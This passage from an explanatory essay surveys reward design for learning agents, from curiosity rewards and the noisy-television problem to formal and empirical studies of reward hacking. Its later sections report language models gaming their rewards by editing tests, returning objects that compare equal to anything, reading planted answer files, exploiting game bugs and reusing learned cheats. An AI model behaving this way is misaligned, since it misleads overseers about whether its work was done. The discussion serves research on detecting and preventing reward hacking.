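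Designers can also produce process rewards automatically by having a policy complete the attempt many times from each step and recording how often it succeeds. If it succeeds 30% of the time before a step and 50% after it, the step's advantage is 0.2. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy, used as process rewards, lead to the same best policy as the true reward. Using advantages this way is closely related to potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential. Rewarding each step by the chance of success can lead to a worse policy, because it rewards the agent for being in a promising position instead of for improving its position.

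These estimates are informative only if the completions sometimes succeed. If a policy fills in the rest of a 40-bit key at random, even an attempt with the first 10 bits right will succeed only about once in a billion completions. With any feasible number of completions, the estimated advantage of every step would almost certainly be zero.

### Rewards that the agent has to measure

So far, the agent has always received its reward automatically. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) considers agents that cannot perceive their reward and can only estimate it through experiments, which may require a lot of resources. For example, an agent might have to ask a person how well it is doing, but no one can answer such questions all the time.

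Some rewards of this kind are impossible to learn. Suppose one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, but the agent observes the same thing whichever it chooses. If each action is equally likely to be the rewarded one, every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 per step, and neither experience nor computation can improve on this. The agent could replace the unknown reward with its expected value, which is 1/2 for both actions. This would not change its expected score, but it would make every policy look optimal and so hide the loss from not knowing the right action.

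Kosoy therefore considers only rewards that depend on differences the agent could in principle detect. Under mild mathematical conditions, for every such reward there is an experiment that eventually ends and gives an unbiased estimate of what the reward was when the experiment began.

An experiment may destroy what it measures. In one example, an agent pulls levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see the result, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the metal. The agent has to open the shutter often enough to learn which levers work, but keep it closed most of the time.

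Suppose an agent can choose between two lever settings, one of which produces a good paperclip on 60% of days and the other on 50%, and that it loses a day's output each time it looks at how a setting performs. It needs about 270 looks to identify the better setting with 95% confidence. Over 1,000 days, it would make about 434 good paperclips this way, fewer than the 550 expected if it picked a setting at random and never looked. Over 10,000 days, it would make more by looking, about 5,790 compared with an expected 5,500.

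Kosoy also analyses an algorithm that alternates between ordinary behaviour and experiments, and proves a limit on how much reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. The proof assumes that every mistake can be reversed and that the agent can observe the state, though the agent may not know which states are valuable. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which metal each ball is made of, but has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier.

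The limit applies to lost reward, not to computing time. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value would let the agent use a standard learning algorithm, but Kosoy warns that this can complicate the reward function, so the algorithm might need much more computation.

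## Can learnable information itself be the reward?

The rewards discussed so far all depend on a task someone has chosen. An agent can also generate an *intrinsic reward* from its own learning, which is useful when it almost never receives the task's reward. This requires a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action.

### The noisy television

The simplest intrinsic reward is the world model's prediction error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with no reward except

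r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²,

where x is the current observation, a is the action, φ(x′) is a network's summary of the next observation, and f is the world model's prediction of that summary. The error is high in unfamiliar places and falls as the model learns them, so the agent moves on.

With the better of two kinds of summary, these agents outscored random play in 75% of 48 Atari games without ever seeing the score. One reason is that losing a life sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it can already predict. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play.

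In a maze of nine rooms, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With the curiosity reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

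The television is a problem because even a perfect model cannot predict the next channel. If there are 32 equally likely channels and the reward is the log loss, the agent gets 5 bits on average each time it changes the channel, however often it has done so before.

Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm or a weak class of models causes the same problem as true randomness. A television that shows the output of a secure pseudorandom generator would therefore attract every polynomial-time agent, even though a short seed determines all its pictures.

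Some agents summarise their observations by leaving out whatever their actions cannot affect. This helps them ignore a television that flickers by itself, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that it fails if the agent has the remote control. Rewarding novelty has a similar weakness. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) explains that a noisy place reliably produces new as well as surprising observations.

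### Rewarding improvement

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, and in the same year proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write a one-step version of this second idea as

r = e(θₜ) − e(θₜ₊₁),

where θₜ is the world model before it trains on the latest observation, θₜ₊₁ is the model afterwards, and e is the error on that observation.

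This version still gives a small reward for noise, because it tests the model on the observation it has just trained on. Suppose a model gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, the coin lands heads, and training raises the forecast to 51%. The model's loss on that toss falls by 0.03 bits. If similar updates continue, the model receives a reward of about 0.03 bits on every later toss without learning anything.

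*Compression progress*, which Schmidhuber developed from the same idea, is the number of bits by which an improvement in the model shortens the description of everything the agent has observed. Recomputing this after every step takes a lot of compute, because the model has to process the whole history each time. Bhaskara and Wang avoid this by using the fact that, over a whole training run, the improvements on any one observation add up to the model's error when it first processes that observation minus its error at the end. Given an estimate of the final error, the agent can receive that difference as a reward immediately.

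A second network, the *critic*, learns to make this estimate. The critic only has to learn how hard an observation is to predict, which is easier than predicting it. In a small grid world with both learnable and random transitions, this reward produced a more accurate world model in less time than rewards for prediction error or for visiting rare states. The experiment does not show whether the critic would work as well for video or text.

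If the world model is too small to learn a pattern, the error from that pattern remains in the final error, and the agent earns nothing for observing it. The reward therefore depends on what this bounded observer can still learn. When the error is log loss, the rewards add up to the prequential estimate of epiplexity, which is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

### Four screens

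Suppose an agent can watch four screens, each showing a million bits. One always shows 0, one shows coin tosses, one shows the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, and one shows a complicated pattern with some noise. The agent's model starts with a loss of 1 bit per bit on each screen. On the constant screen, the loss falls steadily to zero over the first 100 bits. On the patterned screen, it falls steadily to 0.2 over the first 500,000 bits and then stays there. On the coin-toss and pseudorandom screens, it stays at 1.

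The table gives the total reward from each screen. The reward is the model's one-step improvement on fresh data, so the model earns no reward for adjusting to the last coin toss.

| Screen | Prediction error | One-step improvement | Compression progress or prequential epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 50 bits | 1 bit | 50 bits |
| coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | 0 | 0 |
| pseudorandom | 1,000,000 bits | 0 | 0 |
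| learnable pattern | 400,000 bits | 0.8 bits | 200,000 bits |

Prediction error gives the most reward for the two screens from which the agent learns nothing. One-step improvement does not, but it rewards the constant screen slightly more than the pattern because it doesn't account for how much data each improvement helps to predict. Compression progress and the epiplexity estimate both reward the pattern most. An agent with unlimited time could find the generator's seed, and its reward for doing so would be roughly the combined length of the seed and the generator's program.

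An agent also has to decide which screen to watch before it has made any progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study whether past progress predicts future progress. They prove, under particular assumptions about which programs are likely, that expected future progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was. Experiments with three models of computation were consistent with this result. An agent that followed this rule would tend to stay with sources on which it had recently made progress, and could abandon one whose first breakthrough takes a long time.

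### Self-play with learnable tasks

In self-play, a language model trains on tasks it writes itself, acting as a *proposer* that sets problems, a *solver* that attempts them and a *verifier* that marks the answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that such systems keep improving only if each round's data contain more learnable information than the previous round's. Many such systems stop improving early. In one earlier system, the proposer drifted towards trivial problems such as f(x) = x.

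Proposers often earn the most when the solver succeeds half the time, the pass rate at which a pass-or-fail reward can carry a full bit. But this reward is also vulnerable to the noisy-television problem. A proposer could ask for the last bit of a number encrypted with a secure cipher. A solver without the key would be right half the time however long it trained, so the proposer would earn the highest reward for useless questions. An epiplexity estimate would be low for both these questions and trivial ones.

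Liu and colleagues estimated the epiplexity of programming tasks in which the solver had to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples. The program-writing tasks contained the most learnable information. As solvers got larger, the estimate rose and then fell, which Liu and colleagues attribute to larger models memorising the data. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the estimate fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became less varied.

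These results fit the argument but don't establish it. The experiments were small, and none used epiplexity as a reward or showed a system that kept improving because its learnable information kept growing. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the solver more capacity over time and letting the proposer look for outside information, but did not test the two together.

### Learnable novelty

Zhang and Levin (2026) did turn learnable structure into a training objective. *Compositional Objectives* describes their method, which trains an *encoder*, a network that summarises each input as a list of numbers. A fixed random network, the observer, processes the same input, and a linear regression predicts the encoder's summary from the observer's output. The encoder's score is

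S = ½ Σ log₂(1 + η·sⱼ²),

where η is a constant and the sⱼ are the strengths of the regression in its different directions. A constant summary scores zero because there is no variation to predict, and pure noise scores low because the regression finds little it can predict.

The score is higher when a regression spreads the same total squared strength evenly over more directions. If η is 1 and the total is 16, a regression that uses one direction scores 2.0 bits, while one that uses 16 directions equally scores 8 bits.

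*Compositional Objectives* proves with a small example that variety does not guarantee usefulness. Each input consists of three independent coin tosses, and the later task is to report the first toss. One encoder keeps the first and second tosses, while another keeps the second and third. Both get the same score, but the task is trivial with the first encoder, while a learner using the second can only guess.

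The paper also trained three encoders on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The first two used Zhang and Levin's score, one with an observer that saw the whole image and the other with an observer that saw eight partly masked copies. The third encoder's observer saw the masked copies and also received information about how they were related, and the score measured how well this observer could predict the encoder's summary. For the two encoders whose observers saw masked copies, the paper then used one common observer to predict the summaries of new images and measured how much this reduced the prediction error. It also tested how accurately a simple classifier could name an image's category from each encoder's summary.

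| Encoder's score | Observer's input in training | Error reduction | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| learnable novelty | whole image | no figure | 3.19% |
| learnable novelty | masked copies | 18.56% | 7.02% |
| predictability | masked copies and relations | 83.51% | 3.30% |

The most predictable summaries were therefore less than half as useful for classification as the much less predictable ones. All the accuracies are low, and each figure averages only two training runs. The versions also differ in several ways, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the gap.

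### Rewards for informative questions

A designer can reward information about one chosen unknown instead of whatever an agent can learn. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) used such a reward in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* to train a small language model to play Twenty Questions. The model's reward for a question x was the *expected information gain*, the mutual information between the hidden animal θ and the answer y, given the conversation so far. To calculate it, they used a fixed list of 200 animals and had a larger model, GPT-5, estimate how likely each answer was for each animal.

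This reward avoids the noisy-TV problem, where an agent is rewarded for watching random noise. A question with a random answer earns nothing because any given answer has the same probability for every animal.

An alternative is to reward the *realised* gain, the information that the actual answer provides. Suppose the answer to a question is yes for 20 of the 200 animals and no for the rest. The question provides 3.32 bits if the answer is yes and 0.15 if it is no, or 0.47 on average. A question that splits the animals evenly always provides 1 bit. The realised gain therefore sometimes rewards the worse question more, while the expected gain never does.

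Models trained on the realised gain found 34.0% of the animals within 20 questions, compared with 43.3% for models trained on the expected gain. With 150 games for each, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. Models trained on the expected gain also did better on plants and countries, but worse on celebrities (17.3% compared with 23.3%).

The choice of possible answers had a larger effect. A model trained with a list of 100 varied animals found 41.3% of the targets, but one trained with 100 mammals found only 16.7%. On a list of mammals, "Is it a mammal?" provides no information, so the model never learns to ask it.

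Rewarding each question separately also misses questions that only help later. In a simulated diagnosis task with 32 diseases, each diagnostic test is informative in only one of three contexts. Another test reveals the context but nothing about the disease. After five tests, an agent rewarded for the immediate gain identified the disease 30.2% of the time. An agent whose reward also included the gain from the next test learned to check the context first and identified the disease 75.0% of the time. Kriz and colleagues ran this comparison only once.

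They also trained a model on a medical version of Twenty Questions and tested it on MediQ, a simulated consultation in which the model questions a patient. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin cases and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties. These gains are four and five more correct diagnoses, which is encouraging but could be due to chance.

### Higher rewards without better questions

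An agent rewarded only for its final answer, as many designers prefer, can fail to learn that good questions help. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. On MediQ and on a task of inferring a user's preferences, the reward rose during training while the agent's questions became no more informative, and sometimes less.

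One test of whether the agent used the patient's answers in MediQ replaced every answer with "Unknown". This reduced accuracy from 41.25% to 30.50% before training, but only from 61.00% to 55.50% after training. The trained agent was better at guessing the diagnosis from the initial description, but it depended less on what the patient said. It also stuck to its first judgement more often.

Zou and colleagues call this *information self-locking* and trace it to the way two skills, asking good questions and using the answers, depend on each other. If an agent can't use the answers, a good question doesn't improve its final score, so training doesn't reinforce good questions. If its questions are poor, it gets few useful answers to practise on. With the same questions but a system better at using the answers, question quality correlated more strongly with the final reward.

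They also prove, under several assumptions, that when both skills are weak, one small update improves questioning at most in proportion to the current skill at using answers, and improves the use of answers at most in proportion to a weighted sum of both skills. An agent that starts out weak at both can therefore remain so for many updates.

Their remedy, AReW, marks each step as good, bad or neutral. A question is good if it draws out new information, and an update is good if it raises the agent's confidence in the true answer. If an attempt has two good steps and three bad ones, each good step gets 1/2 of a fixed bonus and each bad one loses 1/3 of it. These adjustments add up to zero, so they shift credit between steps without changing the attempt's total reward.

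On one version of the preference task, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.3% with ordinary training, 32.0% with marks for questions and 80.3% with marks for both skills. In the main comparisons, AReW improved 27 of 28 results. But when the researchers reversed half the marks at random, leaving the marks with no information, the model still scored 30.3% on the preference task. Under their theory, such marks should not help, so some of the measured gains may come from variation between runs.

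### Can an agent fake progress?

One objection to rewarding learnable information is that nobody can measure it exactly. If one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can estimate K^t well on every string, so a practical reward has to rely on how well a particular learner compresses the data. An agent that can influence the learner or the data may raise the estimate without learning anything worthwhile.

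The one-step reward covers only the latest observation. An agent could learn one room, forget it while learning another, and then return to earn the same reward again. Bhaskara and Wang note that this reward gives the agent no incentive to preserve what it has learned. Rewarding compression progress over the whole history prevents this if the agent also loses reward when its predictions get worse.

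An agent could also write down 1,000 random decimal digits and memorise them. A prequential estimate would count up to 3,322 bits of learned structure, and the agent could then repeat the process with new digits. Accounting for the whole history doesn't help, because the agent does learn the digits. A designer would have to exclude data the agent produces itself, which would also rule out most self-play.

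K^t is hard to compute, but this matters less than it seems because an exact measure would treat a pseudorandom screen as highly compressible even though the agent could never discover how to compress it. A reward for learning should depend on what the agent can learn, and changes in its loss on new data measure this directly. The agent could still manipulate the reward, but this is harder if it cannot alter the measuring system. Kriz and colleagues, for instance, keep the list of animals and the model that estimates the answers separate from the agent they train.

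*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the noisy television as reward hacking and suggests using prediction error as the potential in potential-based shaping. The agent then gains reward when it turns to the television and loses that reward when it looks away, so watching for longer earns nothing extra. Like other potentials, it preserves the best policy for the task, but it requires a task with its own reward.

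### Learnable but worthless

The other main objection is that learnable information, such as the contents of a telephone directory, may not help with any task the designer cares about. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, as Finzi and colleagues did for epiplexity.

Burda and colleagues reply in part that game designers arrange levels so that players keep meeting new challenges, which may be why curiosity and the score often favour the same behaviour. That reply applies only to environments designed in this way.

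A designer can also add a curiosity reward to the task reward. In a preliminary test on five Atari games with rare rewards, Burda and colleagues gave the curiosity reward a weight of 0.01 and the game's own reward a weight of 1, which improved the score in four of the games. The small weight limits how much an agent can gain from worthless learning, but the curiosity reward from a noisy television could still outweigh a task reward that almost never arrives.

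The most direct reply is to reward only information about something the designer wants to know, as in Twenty Questions. This excludes both the television and the telephone directory, but the designer must list the possible answers in advance. The model trained only on mammals shows how much harm a poor list can do.

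## When does more compute make a reward exploitable?

Even a reward for the task the designer cares about is usually a proxy, so an agent may find a way to raise the reward without doing the task. Whether it finds one depends partly on how hard it can search. Extra computation can first improve the agent's work and then, as it increases further, let the agent find ways to cheat.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

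Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Suppose a set of policies contains a pair, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The proxy is then hackable on that set. If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are *unhackable* on it. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to policies that differ in true reward.

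In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 point per clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always or never cleans each room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Always cleaning only the attic then earns 1 point under both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten earns less under the proxy (0.9) but more under the true reward (1.9).

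The first main theorem generalises this to environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. A reward is *trivial* if every policy in the set gets the same reward, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order. If the set includes all stochastic policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

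A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the agent can adjust these frequencies slightly in every possible direction, and the two rewards are not equivalent, some adjustment raises one sum and lowers the other. The theorem therefore holds for any set of policies that contains some policy and all sufficiently small changes to it. Excluding policies that score badly on the proxy or are very random doesn't help.

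The second theorem is about finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two policies in the set differ in how often they take some action in some state, then every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so the designer's own proxy may still be hackable, like the one that counts only the attic.

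### Policies within reach

Skalse and colleagues leave limited optimisation to future work, so the following is an inference from their definition. Let Π_T be the set of policies that an agent can find with T steps of computation. A program can output only finitely many policies in T steps, so Π_T is finite and the second theorem usually applies. A proxy that is unhackable on Π_T can therefore be hackable on the set of all policies.

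Increasing T adds policies to Π_T without removing any, so a proxy that is hackable at one budget is also hackable at every larger budget. However, Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking, since the agent may never move from the better policy to the worse one.

A finite set of policies can also contain so many similar ones that almost any proxy is hackable on it, though only by a tiny margin. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true rewards differ by less than some threshold. In practice, the useful question is when an optimizer becomes able to find a policy with a higher proxy reward but a much lower true reward.

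Suppose a coding agent has to write a program with ten features. The proxy reward is the number of tests passed out of ten, and the true reward is the number of features that work. The agent uses the policy with the highest proxy reward that it can find.

| Policy | Tests passed | Working features |
|---|---|---|
| poor: writes a crude program | 2 | 2 |
| honest: writes a good program | 8 | 8 |
| exploit: edits the tests | 10 | 0 |

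The agent can find the poor policy in one step. The next table shows what it does if the honest policy takes 100 steps to find and the exploit takes 10,000, and what it does if the two numbers are swapped.

| Steps available | Honest policy cheaper | Exploit cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | poor, 2 features work | poor, 2 features work |
| 1,000 | honest, 8 features work | exploit, 0 features work |
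| 100,000 | exploit, 0 features work | exploit, 0 features work |

If the honest policy takes less computation than the exploit, the proxy is unhackable up to 10,000 steps, and a designer who tests it with 1,000 steps will see nothing wrong. If the exploit takes less computation, the proxy becomes hackable at 100 steps and stays hackable however much computation is added.

More computation can help if an honest solution can score higher than the exploit. Suppose the agent can edit only nine of the tests, and a good program passes all ten. If the exploit takes less compute, an agent with 1,000 steps cheats and passes nine tests, but an agent with 100,000 steps writes the good program. The proxy is still hackable on the larger set of policies, because the exploit still outscores the poor policy, but the agent has no reason to use the exploit. If the exploit and the good program both pass all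 ten tests, the agent gains nothing by switching, so it may keep whichever it finds first.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general result that resembles the case where doing the task honestly takes less compute than exploiting the reward. They give conditions under which a fixed, imperfect objective is safe for an agent that acts simply or at random but leads to catastrophe for an extremely capable one. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

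### Sudden failures in simulated worlds

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments on how reward hacking varies with capability. They defined an agent's optimisation power as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to", which is close to Π_T. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They then trained networks whose sizes differed by factors of 100 to 10,000.

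For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the designer wants short average journeys but rewards a high average speed. Small networks let the cars they control merge onto a motorway, which slows the other traffic a little. Larger networks stop their cars on the slip road. This raises the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway go faster, but the passengers in the stopped cars never arrive.

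Other measures of capability had similar effects. In the Atari game, longer training at first raised both the proxy and the true reward, then lowered the true reward. In the traffic task, finer control of the accelerator left the proxy about the same but lowered the true reward. The two rewards were positively correlated in most of the tasks where hacking occurred, so a positive correlation does not guarantee that a proxy is safe.

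With the other four rewards, extra capability did not lower the true reward. For example, an Atari agent earned its proxy reward by surviving while shooting as little as possible, and its true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Some agents instead found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, where nothing could destroy it.

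These results are consistent with models becoming able to use an exploit at some level of capability. They don't measure how much compute it takes to find the exploit, since a larger network can also represent policies that a smaller one cannot, however long it is trained.

### Optimising against a learned reward

A learned reward model usually fails more gradually. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller proxies on its judgements. They then optimised language models against the proxies with either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one.

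They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n nats. The true reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

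In both formulas, the true reward rises and then falls. For instance, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, when the proxy is used to choose among about 1,400 responses. It returns to its starting level at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion responses. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show how the amount of data limits what optimisation can achieve. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A reward model learns from M comparisons between responses, and a fraction p of all responses suit any given prompt. If the policy's divergence from the original is at most K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

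σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

They also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of this order. Without a limit on K, and with p = 1/2, the maximum gain is 3.7σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.3σ for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only about 41%.

This is a limit on information, so more computation cannot overcome it. If pM is 1,000, the data become the tighter limit at 7.6 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 5,400 responses. Sampling more responses can still raise the proxy, but not the limit on the true reward. The number of samples worth taking is therefore roughly proportional to the number of relevant comparisons.

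Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and training proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the highest true reward followed √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992. A fit to ln M was almost as good, at 0.990, so we can't tell from this proxy alone which formula is right. For two larger proxies, the square root fit better when the comparisons contained no errors.

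### Are larger models more likely to cheat?

According to the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the risks of reward hacking "scale directly with model capabilities". The clearest support comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), in which Beigi, Jin and Huang trained language models to solve programming problems, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The tests had three deliberate weaknesses. One let a program pass every comparison with the right answer by returning an object that counts as equal to anything.

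With the same reward and training budget, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up cheating on 8% of attempts, one with 7 billion on 48% and one with 14 billion on 65%. An attempt counted as cheating if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on a complete set. The smallest model could rarely explain how a program might pass the flawed tests without solving the problem, which suggests the exploits were beyond its ability.

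The largest of the three models behaved as in the example where the honest policy takes less compute. It first learned to solve problems, and its score on the complete tests peaked at 49% after about 100 training steps. It then wrote more programs that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones. It began cheating frequently at about step 164. By the end, it scored 86% on the flawed tests and 12% on the complete ones.

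Other results do not show more hacking in larger models. Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started better and gained less, but the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes, and warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

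The type of exploit may explain the difference. Almost any model can write longer answers, so a model does not need extra capability to exploit a reward for length, and extra capability may help it find something better. Returning an object that compares equal to everything requires knowledge of programming. If so, larger models hack more when the exploit is too difficult for smaller ones, which is a narrower claim than the survey's.

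Capability also explains little of the difference in cheating rates among recent commercial and open models. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested twelve of them on 21 text games with planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the solution. On average, the models cheated in 17.2% of runs of three games. The correlation between a model's cheating rate and its success rate in games where it did not cheat works out at 0.33, or 0.08 without the weakest player, Gemma 4 31B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3% of games honestly and cheated in 9.5% of runs, while GLM-5.1 won 56.9% and cheated in 25.9%. Training probably explains more of the difference than ability does.

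### The relative cost of solutions and exploits

Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty of honest play and of cheating separately, which tests the account more directly. In one experiment, five models played three single-player games at five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the number of guesses allowed fell from six at the easiest level to two at the hardest. The models could cheat by looking for a file with the answer or by exploiting a bug in the game's code. In Wordle, the bug filled in the missing letters of a short guess from the secret word.

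Most models cheated more as the games became harder. In two of the games, harder puzzles also take longer, which gives a model more time to come across a way to cheat. Extra time can't explain the result in Wordle, where the harder versions allow fewer guesses. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, so the overall trend is more reliable than the cheating rate for any one combination.

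In another experiment, Roth and colleagues kept Wordle the same but varied how hard the answer file was to reach, using six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the file's location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among many others, with the key in a separate folder. Cheating declined as the file became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, cheated every time at the easiest level and never at the other five.

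Both results are what the account predicts if models tend to take the route that needs less computation. They also suggest defending against exploits by making them require a lot of computation, for example by encrypting the answer file with a secure cipher and keeping the key out of the model's reach.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning an exploit requires. They cut off a model's written reasoning at different points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how often the answer earned the reward. A model that solves the problem usually needs most of its reasoning to earn the reward, but one that cheats can often earn it after a small part, even if its full reasoning looks honest.

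In one maths experiment, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the scoring program accepted any negative number, and some models reasoned as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result. In both experiments, models that had learned to cheat could earn the reward much earlier in their reasoning than models trained without the loophole.

This measures the effort needed to use an exploit, which can be much less than the effort needed to find it. A test-editing trick might take thousands of attempts to discover and one line of code to repeat. In another test, Wang and colleagues openly gave the correct answer in the prompt, but made the exploit harder to learn by writing the answer as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn to use calculations with more steps, but its reward ended close to the maximum in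 every version. In these tests, making the exploit harder to learn only delayed cheating, because training continued long enough for the model to find it.

Blocking a known exploit can have a similarly limited effect if others remain. Beigi and colleagues took their 14-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to cheat, and continued training copies of it, each with two of the three weaknesses repaired. Within 60 training steps, the copies were exploiting the remaining weakness in 49% to 61% of attempts, depending on which one it was.

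### Exploits that need little or no search

Agents explore partly at random, so the amount of compute needed to find a policy varies, and Π_T doesn't have the sharp boundary we have assumed so far. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit, an agent has a 9.5% chance of finding it in 1,000 attempts, a 63% chance in 10,000 and a near certainty in 100,000. Two training runs with the same setup can therefore end differently, and a small trial that finds no exploit is weak evidence that a run 100 times as long won't find one. The earlier question of coverage applies to bad behaviour as well as good.

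A weak agent can also exploit a reward by chance. Roth and colleagues note that a less capable model may trigger a bug without understanding it, or open a file out of curiosity. In training, the reward would reinforce such an accident just as it would a deliberate exploit.

Past training also affects how much compute a model needs to reach an exploit. Beigi and colleagues switched their cheating model to the complete tests for 80 steps, and cheating fell from 40% of attempts to 3%. When they restored the flawed tests, it returned to 25% within 22 steps, although the original model had needed 164 steps to reach that level. Training on the complete tests had reduced the model's use of the exploits without erasing what it had learned about them. The policies within reach therefore depend on the starting policy as well as on T. The starting policy also affects how many bits an agent still has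 to learn.

An exploit learned in one setting can also take little compute to use in another. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the answer file, but once they had cheated, they almost always did so again. Beigi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ones. In their own experiment, checkpoints that could explain the exploits better also gave more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. Both measures rose during training, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other.

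Pretraining may give a model what it needs to exploit a reward before any search begins. Roth and colleagues did not train the models on their games, yet some models read the source code, recognised the bug and used it within a single game. They could do this because they had already learned to read code and recognise bugs. Such a model may need only a few hundred words of reasoning to find an exploit, so a designer who counts only training steps will greatly overestimate the compute required.

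The account also assumes that an agent always uses the policy with the highest proxy reward. Of the models that Beigi and colleagues trained, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B explained exploits best, but it cheated less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. Roth and colleagues found that telling models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. Threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect, and Claude and Gemini even cheated less when threatened. In one game of Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the bug with short guesses and decided not to use it because that would break the rules, but it kept looking for where the game stored the secret word.

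## What can an overseer weaker than the agent guarantee?

A fixed reward keeps whatever flaws it has, so a designer may prefer to have an overseer (a person or an AI system) examine each attempt and decide its reward. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a basic difficulty with this, the *informed oversight* problem. An agent can know things about its own answer that the overseer does not, and the overseer cannot correctly account for those things when it sets the reward.

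### Answers the overseer cannot judge

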